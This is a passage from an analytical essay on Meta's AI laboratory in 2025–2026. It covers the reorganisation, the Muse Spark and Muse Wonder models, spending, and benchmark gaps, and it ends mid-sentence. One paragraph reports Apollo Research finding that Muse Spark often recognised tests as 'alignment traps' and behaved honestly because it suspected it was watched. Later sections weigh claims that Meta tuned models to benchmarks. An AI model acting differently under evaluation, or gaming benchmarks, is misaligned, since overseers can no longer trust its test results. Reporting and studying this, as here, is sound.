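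### Job cuts and LeCun's departure

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, roughly a fifth of the division. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. His reasoning is consistent with the diagnosis of Llama 4 behind the reorganisation, but the cuts also removed people with years of experience of Meta's systems while the company was paying heavily to attract newcomers. Tian Yuandong, the FAIR research director who had described conflicts over computing power, was among those laid off.

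LeCun announced in November that he was leaving after 12 years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which would pursue the alternative to language models that he had proposed in 2022. He left mainly because he thought Meta and the other leading companies were heading for a dead end. Since the summer he had also been reporting to Wang, who was 37 years younger and had built his career on supplying data for language models. After leaving, LeCun spoke dismissively in interviews of Wang's research experience.

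Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, saw LeCun's departure as evidence that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next innovation and was "scrambling to match OpenAI by cloning ChatGPT". That describes Meta's priorities fairly, but a company a year behind in the field's most valuable technology has good reason to copy the leader. LeCun's exit probably did little harm to Meta's language models, since by his own account he had hardly worked on them after the first LLaMA. It did hurt FAIR, and Meta's chances of leading if he turns out to be right. Several colleagues from Meta, including the FAIR research director Mike Rabbat, joined his company, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

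### Friction with the rest of Meta

By December 2025 the tension between TBD Lab and longer-serving staff was public. The New York Times reported on it under the headline *Meta's new A.I. superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*. Sources later told the Financial Times that Wang and some other executives disagreed about what the new models were for. Wang wanted to improve the models first, while the others were more concerned with getting AI products out quickly. One insider said Wang gave staff presentations, called "Vibe Checks", about AI intelligent enough to solve the world's problems, while others at Meta were thinking about social media.

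Executives had been having some version of this argument since 2023, when Zuckerberg set up GenAI as a product group. This time the person training the models had enough power to put capability first. His critics within Meta called his leadership frenetic and said he exaggerated modest progress, while his admirers thought the group had achieved a great deal in a short time. Both opinions come mostly from people with a stake in the outcome, and Muse Spark is better evidence than either.

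### Avocado and its delay

Meta planned to release its next general model, code-named Avocado, in March 2026. On 12 March, Eli Tan of The New York Times reported that Meta had delayed it to at least May. According to the passage quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2026), Avocado had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It did better than Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, but worse than Gemini 3.0.

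A person familiar with the matter separately gave Reuters (*Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*, 2026) the same ranking and said Meta would release Avocado in May or June. Google had released Gemini 2.5 twelve months before these reports and Gemini 3.0 four months before them, so if the sources were right, Avocado was four to twelve months behind Google.

Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but had not decided to do so, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. Licensing it would have been humiliating for a company that had argued for years that it must not depend on a rival's AI, but it would also have been a sensible way to improve Meta AI while Meta's own models caught up. Meta was already planning a successor to Avocado, called Watermelon.

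The delay is weak evidence of trouble. Meta also delayed Llama 4, but then released it with serious weaknesses and a misleading leaderboard score. This time Meta held the model back because it did badly on internal tests, which suggests that the company now had tests that could reveal such weaknesses and managers who took the results seriously.

Meta released Muse Spark less than four weeks after these reports. It was very probably Avocado, though Meta's launch posts don't mention the code name. Meta called Muse Spark the first model from MSL, so no earlier release could have been Avocado. The weaknesses also match. Tan's sources named coding as a problem, and Meta admitted at launch that Muse Spark had "performance gaps" in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

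The dates fit less well, because the sources had said May at the earliest. The sources may have been repeating a cautious internal plan, or Muse Spark may have been a smaller Avocado model that was ready sooner, since Meta described it as small and had larger models in development.

### How Meta trained Muse Spark

Meta published two posts on the day it released Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), written for the general public, described the model as "small and fast by design". Meta planned to use each model in the new series to test its methods before training a bigger one. This reversed the plan for Llama 4, in which the largest model taught the smaller ones.

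In the second, more technical post, Meta (2026) wrote that it had rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, changing the model's architecture, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, and the selection of data. To test the changes, its researchers trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to training compute. They then compared how much compute the old and new methods needed to reach the same performance. Meta concluded that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

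A tenfold saving can come from a fairly small improvement in the model. Scaling laws often have the form:

error = A × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the training compute, A and b are constants, and the error measures how badly a model predicts text. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers found that b was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute reduces the error by only 11%. A new method that reduces the error by 11% at the same compute therefore has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

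Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, judging by its parameters and training tokens. A tenth of that is less than Meta used for OPT-175B, its first copy of GPT-3, which finished training in January 2022. If the claim is correct, Meta could have built a model as good as Maverick with the processors it used for OPT-175B.

There are reasons to discount the figure somewhat. Meta trained Maverick using Behemoth, which took far more compute, and doesn't explain whether the comparison counts any of Behemoth's compute. Meta also estimated the saving from a curve fitted to small models, and some improvements shrink as models grow. Maverick was a disappointing model from a year earlier, and every good laboratory had become more efficient since. Meta also claimed better efficiency than the leading base models available for comparison, which would be a greater achievement, but gave no multiple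 for that in the text of its post.

The claim also doesn't show how much compute Muse Spark itself used. *Life After Llama* lists the number of parameters, the architecture and the training data among the details Meta did not disclose. Without them, outsiders can't use the usual formula to estimate the model's compute.

Post-training changed as much as pretraining. Meta had not managed to release a reasoning model in the Llama 4 family, but Muse Spark is one. To check whether reinforcement learning was working, Meta tracked how often the model solved a training problem in one attempt and how often it solved it at least once in 16. If the first rate rises while the second falls, the model has become more consistent but is exploring fewer approaches. Both rates rose steadily for Muse Spark, and so did its accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

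Meta also penalised the model for thinking too long, because it planned to offer the model to billions of people and every extra token costs money. On some tests, such as competition mathematics, the model first improved by writing longer solutions. Under the penalty, it learned to solve the problems in far fewer tokens, then lengthened its solutions again and improved further. For harder questions, Meta added a mode in which several copies of the model work in parallel, which uses more computing power than a single copy but takes little longer.

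Before the launch, Apollo Research, an outside tester that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model often described a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with ordinary users. Meta found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in a small number of tests, none of them about dangerous abilities, and decided that this was not a reason to delay the release.

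### Did Meta really start again?

Meta wrote that it had rebuilt its AI systems "from the ground up", and Wang suggested that his group had developed Muse Spark from scratch. People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that Muse Spark used some of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4. Wang's remarks annoyed employees who felt he was ignoring the Llama team's contribution.

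The newspaper's version is more believable. Several people told the newspaper that TBD Lab had trouble writing an entirely new training codebase, which would explain why the group fell back on the old one. The sources may have wanted credit for their own work, but nine months is very little time to replace everything, and Meta would have had little reason to discard useful data. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Meta could have designed a new architecture and training methods while still using old code to prepare text or run machines.

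If parts of Llama 4's code and data were good enough to reuse in a much better model, then Meta's problem in 2025 was less a lack of good materials than what the Llama 4 team did with them. But nobody outside Meta knows how much TBD Lab kept, and the lab may have cleaned the data thoroughly before reusing it.

### From open weights to closed, and partly back

Meta did not let the public download Muse Spark. People could use it through the Meta AI app and website, and Meta gave selected partners a private preview of the interface that lets other software call the model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama.

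Meta had been moving toward this change for almost a year. In June 2025, before MSL existed, executives in Meta's AI division discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Times article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Several people later told the Financial Times that Wang had argued for more emphasis on proprietary models.

By 2026, Meta was also spending far more on AI than it had been at the time of Llama 3, and its investors wanted to know how it would earn the money back. DeepSeek, which had learned from Llama's published design, had since overtaken it. If Meta believed it had become unusually efficient at training, it also had more to lose by letting competitors examine its models.

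Meta hoped, however, to release future versions of Muse Spark openly, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's short-message network, that the Muse family would include new open models.

The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters and was distilled from the larger Muse model. Stored at four bits per parameter, it would take about 15 GB, so it can run on a good laptop. Meta released it under the Apache licence, which, unlike Llama 2's, lets even Meta's largest competitors use, change and sell the software.

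Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, within a few weeks. In an essay explaining the policy, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needed open models better than those of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that he opposed restricting foreign open models and asked the US government to remove obstacles for American ones, such as disadvantages in obtaining training data.

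Nolan suggests that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica made the point more bluntly in the title of its 2026 article, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*. The open-model policy was convenient for Meta as well as principled, because a company can be the most important supplier of open models without having the best model.

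If Meta had released only Glimmer, it would have been doing what OpenAI and Google had both done, giving away small models and keeping the best for itself. The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 went further, and it came only four months after Meta had closed the original Muse Spark. Developers who had built products on Llama had reason to wonder how long the new policy would last.

### Capital spending and Prometheus

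Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, by the definition in its results. In January 2026, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, citing both MSL and its core business. In July, Meta (2026) expected $130 billion to $145 billion, and in October it raised the lower figure to $135 billion, as Gerut reports. The midpoint of the new range, $140 billion, is almost twice the 2025 total and more than three and a half times the 2024 total.

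Meta spent $65.9 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The spending had begun to strain its finances. Long-term debt doubled during 2025 to $58.7 billion. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Meta also agreed to a large legal settlement that quarter, so AI may not account for the whole decline. The company planned to move money from Reality Labs to AI, which would reverse the priorities Zuckerberg had set when he renamed it after the metaverse.

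Much of the new computing power will come from very large data centres. Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that the first, Prometheus, would start operating in 2026. It is in New Albany, Ohio, and Meta designed it to use about one gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To get it running sooner, the company put some equipment in weatherproof tents instead of waiting for permanent buildings. A second project, Hyperion in Louisiana, could eventually use five gigawatts.

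An Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included. One gigawatt could therefore supply:

1,000,000 kilowatts / 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 700,000 processors

Llama 3.1's largest training run used 16,000 H100 GPUs. Meta's Prometheus cluster uses newer chips, which draw more power but do more computation per watt, so the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in electricity use.

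SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that Meta's training compute would rival OpenAI's, and that Meta would go from "GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich" per researcher. Meta owned plenty of GPUs in 2023 and 2024 but divided them among many more people and products. A group as small as TBD Lab could run more experiments per person even before the new data centres opened.

Prometheus probably contributed little to Muse Spark. Meta had finished training the model by early April 2026, when the site could have been running for a few months at most, and Meta described the model as small. The improvement over Llama 4 therefore came mainly from better methods and the people who developed them, while most of the $140 billion was for models Meta had yet to build.

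## How close is Meta to the frontier at the end of 2026?

In October 2026, a Meta model available only to subscribers to the company's coding tool came within two points of the best model on the Artificial Analysis index. By early December, Meta was well behind again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released better models, and Meta's highest-scoring model on the revised index, Muse Wonder, was 17 points below the third-place model.

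### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Muse Spark recovered most of the ground that Meta had lost with Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the company's index in April, which put it fourth. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 53, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI models. Artificial Analysis gave Llama 4 Maverick 18, which must be a later rescoring, because Maverick had about 50 on the version of the index used at its release.

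Muse Spark was strongest at interpreting images and answering medical questions. It scored 80.5% on a test of visual reasoning, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Meta's own results, it beat all three leading rivals on a set of hard health questions. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, it scored 89.5%, while the three rivals scored between 92.7% and 94.3%, according to Fortune.

Muse Spark was much weaker as an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. On a test of realistic office work, it scored 1427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1676. By the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer GPT-5.4's work about 81% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored even lower than Muse Spark, so a model could lead the index in April without being a good agent.

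Meta then released a new model every month or two. The table compares each one with the best rival at the time. The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the August figures from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, and the September figures from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October scores for Wonder Full and its rivals come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed the index several times during this period, so scores can't be compared across rows.

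| Release in 2026 | Meta's score | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | 52 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | 61 (62 in a limited preview) | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 (4 in the preview) |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | 52 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 6 |
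| Muse Wonder Full, 12 October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

On the July version of the index, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 and the first Muse Spark scored 43, so Meta had gained eight points in three months. The new model looks like a step backward from the first one's earlier score because the index had become harder. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.4, which had been one of the two best models in April, but Anthropic and OpenAI now had newer models that scored eight or nine points higher.

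Muse Spark 1.3 was the first Meta model that Artificial Analysis described as reaching the frontier. The public version cost an average of $0.55 per task on the index, compared with $0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score. Most of version 1.3's improvement over version 1.2 came from agentic work, which had been Muse Spark's main weakness in April. The preview version scored 52% on a test of banking customer service, the best result of any model.

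Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among AI laboratories, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was seventh. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's flagship was more than two months late and that its best available model was in tenth place. Alexandr Wang mocked Google on X, writing "gemini who?" Meta's place in the top three lasted less than four weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Google's new model 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark 1.3 had 48 on the version of the index introduced in September, according to a copy of Artificial Analysis' announcement in The Code, a technology newsletter.

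Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) identified them as Watermelon, the planned successor to Avocado, and quoted Wang calling them "true frontier models". Meta had trained them at Prometheus, its new data centre in Ohio, so they were the first test of whether its heavy spending on computing would produce better models.

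GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in both September and October, which suggests that Artificial Analysis used the same version of the index both times. If so, Meta's best score rose from 48 to 56 in six weeks, while the best score of any rival rose from 53 to 58. Wonder Full beat GPT-6 Astra and tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was two points behind the leader, which is close enough to count as a frontier model, so Wang's description of it was fair. The description is more doubtful for the ordinary Wonder, which was six points behind the leader, though only one point below GPT-6 Astra.

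### November and December

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October. Wonder scores 44 on it, eight points lower than at the model's launch, although the model itself had not become worse. Its rivals score much higher on version 5, so the revision changes how far behind Meta appears to be.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put another Google model in first place on 28 October, with 59 points. By 18 November, three newer models had passed it. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the first two places and Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, in third with 61.

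Neon was also slightly cheaper to run than Wonder, at $6.44 per task on the index compared with $6.95. Meta was selling near-frontier performance at a low price in September, but two months later its most expensive public model was 17 points behind a cheaper one.

On 4 December, Artificial Analysis' *Meta* listed eight Meta models and settings, with Wonder first at 44 and Muse Spark 1.3 next at 37. It gave no overall rank and did not include Wonder Full. If Wonder Full had kept its four-point lead over Wonder, it would have scored about 48, 13 points below Neon.

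Meta was therefore fourth at best among laboratories in early December, and may have been lower, because at least two other companies were close. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was rated 1678 on the simulated business projects that form part of the index. Meta's Wonder was rated 1659, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, 1638. These ratings cover only one of nine tests and are too close to settle the order of the three companies.

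The business projects were one of Wonder's best tests. It beat Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the whole index at the time but was rated only 1609 on these projects. The result is also slight evidence against the worry that the graders, which are rivals' models, treat Meta unfairly. Google has since overtaken Meta on this test as well, with Neon reaching 1700.

Meta did better in small models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compared Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November, with Claude Haiku 5.5. Both scored 36, but Ember cost $0.14 per task and Haiku $0.41. On a separate index of coding agents, Ember scored 46, Haiku 37 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 31, with each model running in its own developer's coding tool.

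Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. On a test of general knowledge, it answered 21.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku. Ember declined to answer 64% of them, which limited how many answers it made up. This is a reasonable compromise for a model that developers will use mostly for routine jobs such as extracting data from documents, which already contain the facts it needs.

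Ember's published scores also depend heavily on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis reports 68.1% for it on a test of automated business tasks. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports 37.8 on what appears to be the same test. Meta may be counting only tasks that the model finished completely, but comparing one company's score from Artificial Analysis with another's from Meta would be meaningless.

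### The gap in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for comparing 2026 with earlier years. Its best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap in points can be converted into time:

months behind = 12 × gap / 14

Meta's Muse Spark scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, the same week the top score reached 158, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*. That four-point gap corresponds to about 3.4 months.

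That figure is very uncertain. Epoch's range for Muse Spark was about six points wide, or three points either way. If the leader's score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the error in the gap would be:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, or 3.6 months

In April, Meta could therefore have been level with the leader or about seven months behind. The conversion also assumes that the frontier advances steadily, but it jumps when laboratories release new models.

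The best score at the time of Llama 4's release has to be estimated. GPT-5 scored 150 four months later, in August 2025, so at a rise of 14 points a year, the best model at Llama 4's release would have scored about 145. Llama 4 Maverick scored 132, which put it about 13 points, or 11 months, behind. That is consistent with its narrow lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then nine months old.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. By that rule, the best models in April 2025 could handle tasks about six times as long as Maverick could, and the best models a year later could handle tasks less than twice as long as Muse Spark could. The relationship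 may have changed since, and Muse Spark's poor results as an agent suggest that this estimate understates its lag on long tasks.

The table has no Epoch scores for Meta after April 2026. Points on the Artificial Analysis index don't convert into months, but the age of the rivals Meta has matched gives a rough limit on how far behind it is. In October, Wonder Full scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1, which had shared first place in September, so it was probably less than two months behind. In December, Wonder was still behind Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced on 30 September. Argon was nine points below Carbon when Carbon came out. That puts Argon at about 50 on version 5, where Wonder scored 44.

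| Date | Meta's model | Rival | Index | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 128 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 | Epoch AI | 2 to 4 months |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, 132 | Best model, about 145 | Epoch AI | 11 months |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, 154 | Best model, 158 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Artificial Analysis | Under 2 months |
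| December 2026 | Muse Wonder, 44 | Gemini 4 Neon, 61 | Artificial Analysis | More than 2 months |

The lag for July 2024 is a range because it's uncertain how fast the frontier was advancing before reasoning models. A two-point gap amounts to less than two months at 14 points a year, but four months at six. Every lag based on Epoch's scores also has an error of three or four months, so the index can't show whether Meta was closer in July 2024 or in April 2026. It does show that Meta was much further behind in April 2025 than in either month.

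The last two rows exaggerate how quickly Meta's position changed, because Wonder Full is a better model than Wonder and Artificial Analysis used different tests in each month. But at least some of the change came from new releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta had not released a larger model in response.

### Did Meta tune Muse Wonder to benchmarks?

Within a week of Wonder's release, developers accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on popular benchmarks while neglecting everything else. The LMArena episode had already given them reason to distrust Meta's benchmark results.

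BridgeMind, a community of developers, made the accusation, which Zheng (郑, 2026) describes in detail in *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀*. BridgeMind asked Wonder to program a three-dimensional lava lamp with a transparent glass case, moving lava and realistic lighting, and Wonder produced a red cylinder. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Meta, replied "Hmm" to a post about it.

Wang answered that his team had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations and games, and that perhaps it should have. He still encouraged developers to try Wonder for programming. His reply is believable, because Meta had already listed spatial reasoning, and 3D tasks in particular, as a weakness in its technical documentation. But it also supports part of the criticism, because if a model needs special training for each kind of task that people might show off online, its high scores on other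 tasks are a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones. Meta had also invited this kind of test by including a playable 3D kitchen game, built by Wonder, in its launch post.

Zheng suggests a technical reason for the failure. Reinforcement learning depends on automatic checks, which work well for repairs to ordinary software but not for graphics. A program that draws a lava lamp can run without errors and still draw the glass as a solid block. To fix the mistake, the model has to take a picture of the result, recognise what is wrong and connect it to a line of code. It gets little practice at this from training on ordinary software faults. But nobody can say which step failed without a full record of Wonder's attempt.

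One lamp is very little evidence of benchmark tuning. BridgeMind tested the ordinary Wonder, while some of Meta's most impressive results came from Wonder Full. A model can also be bad at 3D graphics and good at many other unfamiliar tasks. Zheng proposes a more informative experiment that moves gradually away from what the model has practised. A tester could start with bugs in software the model has never seen, then require unfamiliar programming tools, and finally set visual tasks that have no automatic test.

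Meta's launch results also compare whole products, so they don't establish which company has the best model. Wonder Full scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. An agent's score on such a test depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, shortens its notes and helps it recover from errors. Meta acknowledges in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between the products.

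### Meta's test of unfamiliar tasks

Meta had anticipated the complaint. *Muse Wonder* (2026) includes an experiment on whether post-training gains carry over to other work. Meta's researchers divided their evaluations into tasks they had targeted during post-training and tasks they had not. They ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted each model's score on the untargeted tasks against its score on the targeted ones.

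Some invented numbers show how to read the plot. Suppose Spark 1.3 scores 50 on targeted tasks and 40 on untargeted ones at low effort, and 60 and 46 at high effort. It gains 0.6 of a point on untargeted tasks for each point on targeted ones, so if the trend continued, a model scoring 70 on targeted tasks would score 52 on untargeted ones. A model that reached 70 purely by practicing the targeted tasks would score below 52. If Wonder Full scores 70 and 55, it is three points above the line, and its abilities carry over to untargeted tasks better than Spark 1.3's did.

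Meta reports that Wonder Full was above the line, and says this is because it has a larger and stronger base model (the model after pretraining). This is plausible, since a model that learned more in pretraining has more to draw on when a task is new. But the two models probably differ in their post-training as well, and comparing only two models can't separate the causes.

The experiment is good evidence that Wonder Full's improvement over Spark 1.3 was not only benchmark tuning, but much weaker evidence that Wonder Full is as versatile as its rivals. The plot contains no model from another company, so if Spark 1.3 was unusually narrow, Wonder Full could be well above Spark 1.3's line and still below Claude or Gemini. Meta also chose which tasks to call untargeted. Repairing unfamiliar software counts as a new task for a model trained to repair other software, but it is far closer to that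 training than building a lava lamp is. An average over many tasks can also rise while the model keeps failing completely at one of them.

Changes to the Artificial Analysis index provide a rough outside check on whether Meta tuned its models to the old tests. If it did, its models should have lost more points than their rivals whenever Artificial Analysis replaced those tests. The table shows how the same models' scores changed from one version of the index to the next.

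| Period of revision in 2026 | Meta's models | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | Muse Spark, 52 to 43 | GPT-5.4, 57 to 51 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, 62 to 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 to 53; Claude Opus 5, 63 to 51; GPT-5.6 Sol, 61 to 47 |
| October to December | Muse Spark 1.3, 48 to 37; Muse Wonder, 52 to 44 | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 to about 50 |

Meta's models lost more than the available rivals in the first and last periods, and about as much in September. Mild tuning would produce this pattern, but the new tests could also explain it without tuning. They may have put more weight on abilities that Meta's models had always lacked. If Wonder shares Ember's poor factual knowledge, for example, a harder knowledge test would lower its score whether or not Meta had tuned it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost points under new tests, falling from 57 in April to 30 by the end of September.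 But when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders in August, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than any other model.

The figures cover too few rivals to prove that Meta trained for the benchmarks. But they are a reason to trust Wonder's 44 on the newer tests more than its 52 on the older ones when judging how it would handle unfamiliar work.

### Who uses the models?

In May 2025, weeks after Llama 4 disappointed developers, Zuckerberg said a billion people used Meta AI every month. The size of Meta's audience is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its models.

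Use by developers would be better evidence, because a programmer who pays for a model can easily switch to another. Meta now competes for these customers with a coding tool, Muse Code, and by selling other companies access to its models for use in their software. When Meta released Ember, it published praise from companies that had tried the model, including Box and Oracle. These endorsements don't show how many companies were paying for Ember or had replaced a competitor's model with it.

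When Wonder came out, most users of Meta's assistant did not get the company's best model. Meta planned to bring Wonder to the assistant's paying subscribers first, and later to use it to develop specialised models for everyone. It offered Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. Wonder cost $6.95 for an average task on the Artificial Analysis index, about 50 times as much as Ember, so it would be very expensive to offer free to a billion people.

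## Does late entry, strategy or execution best explain the gap?

Poor execution best explains why Meta fell so far behind between July 2024 and April 2025, because it began that period with the chips it needed and a newly released model close to the frontier. Its weak position in 2022 was due more to its late commitment to large language models, which was largely a result of its strategy. The recovery in 2026 is only limited evidence for any one explanation, because Meta changed its leaders, researchers, methods and budget at almost the same time.

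### The argument for bad execution

People who blame execution tend to argue as follows:

1. Meta opened its AI laboratory before OpenAI existed.
2. Meta had the talent, money and chips to build a frontier model.
3. Laboratories that started later passed it.
4. Therefore, Meta's starting date can't explain the gap.

Even if all this is correct, it doesn't show that poor execution caused the gap. A company that started early and had plenty of money could have fallen behind because it worked badly or because it was working on something else. Blaming execution also requires showing that Meta was seriously trying to build a leading language model, which is easy for Llama 3 and Llama 4 but much harder for the years before ChatGPT.

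FAIR was founded two years before OpenAI, but this is misleading as evidence of a head start because FAIR spent its early years mostly on vision, speech and translation. Meta released its first model of GPT-3's size two years after OpenAI did.

Nobody disputes that Meta had the money. Its capital spending was $28 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2025), many times what Anthropic spent on computing. The second premise's other claims, that Meta had the talent and the computing power, are less certain. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2025 that Zuckerberg had identified these as Meta's two core shortcomings.

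Meta spread its many chips over many teams and products, but this didn't leave Llama 4 short, since Behemoth alone trained on 32,000 GPUs. Meta did lack talent, but only a small number of people. Zuckerberg wanted "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers", he said in an interview quoted in Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*. Meta's bad organisation made these people harder to hire, so the talent shortage is a poor excuse for it. A news report quoted in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* mentions restructurings that left prospective recruits unsure who was in charge of what.

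### Laboratories that started later

The table compares Meta with five competitors. Choosing the model that first made each laboratory competitive requires some judgement, but moving any of these dates by six months would not change the overall comparison.

| Laboratory | Started | First competitive large language model | Time taken | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4½ years | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 |
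| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 3 years | An estimated $433 million of computing in 2023 |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | About 2 years | About $12 billion raised in 2024, and at least 100,000 GPUs |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 1½ years | 2,048 GPUs for the main training run, and a hedge fund as its parent |
| Google | 2011 (Google Brain) | PaLM, April 2022 | About 11 years | Advertising profits, and its own AI chips from 2015 |
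| Meta | December 2013 (FAIR) | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 10½ years | About 150,000 H100 GPUs received in 2023 |

DeepSeek is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that Meta simply started too late. It was younger and poorer than Meta, and American export controls limited it to a slower version of Nvidia's H100. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's main training run at about $5.6 million, though this excludes earlier experiments and the price of the hardware.

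Anthropic is a weaker example. It was new in 2021, but several of its founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI and had more experience with very large language models than anyone at Meta. xAI also recruited its founding team from established laboratories, but it has had trouble keeping them. LeCun called xAI "kind of a failure" because those founders had left (TechSpot, *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*, 2026). He now runs his own start-up, so he isn't a neutral judge of others, but xAI's lead over Meta did prove temporary. In October 2026, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored slightly lower than Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's simulated business projects.

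Starting late also has advantages. DeepSeek's first general model largely followed LLaMA's published design, and copying a design takes much less work than discovering it. It is therefore less embarrassing for Meta that younger companies overtook it. However, Meta could also read its rivals' papers, including DeepSeek's.

The table also leaves out companies that failed. Inflection and Adept, both founded in 2022, never became leading laboratories. Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders, and Amazon hired Adept's. When many start-ups try the same thing, a few will probably do it extremely well. Being overtaken by those few shows that Meta did worse than the best start-ups, but not that it did worse than a typical company would have with the same resources.

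A better argument against late entry as the explanation is that the gap was still small in July 2024. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 was then 2 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while in April 2025 Maverick was about 13 points behind the best model. Over that period, Meta's best score rose by 4 points and the frontier's by about 15. These figures could be off by several points, but most of the gap clearly opened in less than nine months. FAIR's founding date can't explain why the gap grew then, and neither can anything else that was equally true in July 2024.

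Zuckerberg had an answer to this. In the July 2025 interview, he said that the rest of the field was "accelerating". The index supports him. Llama 3.1 and Maverick came out about 8.4 months apart, so Meta's rate of progress was:

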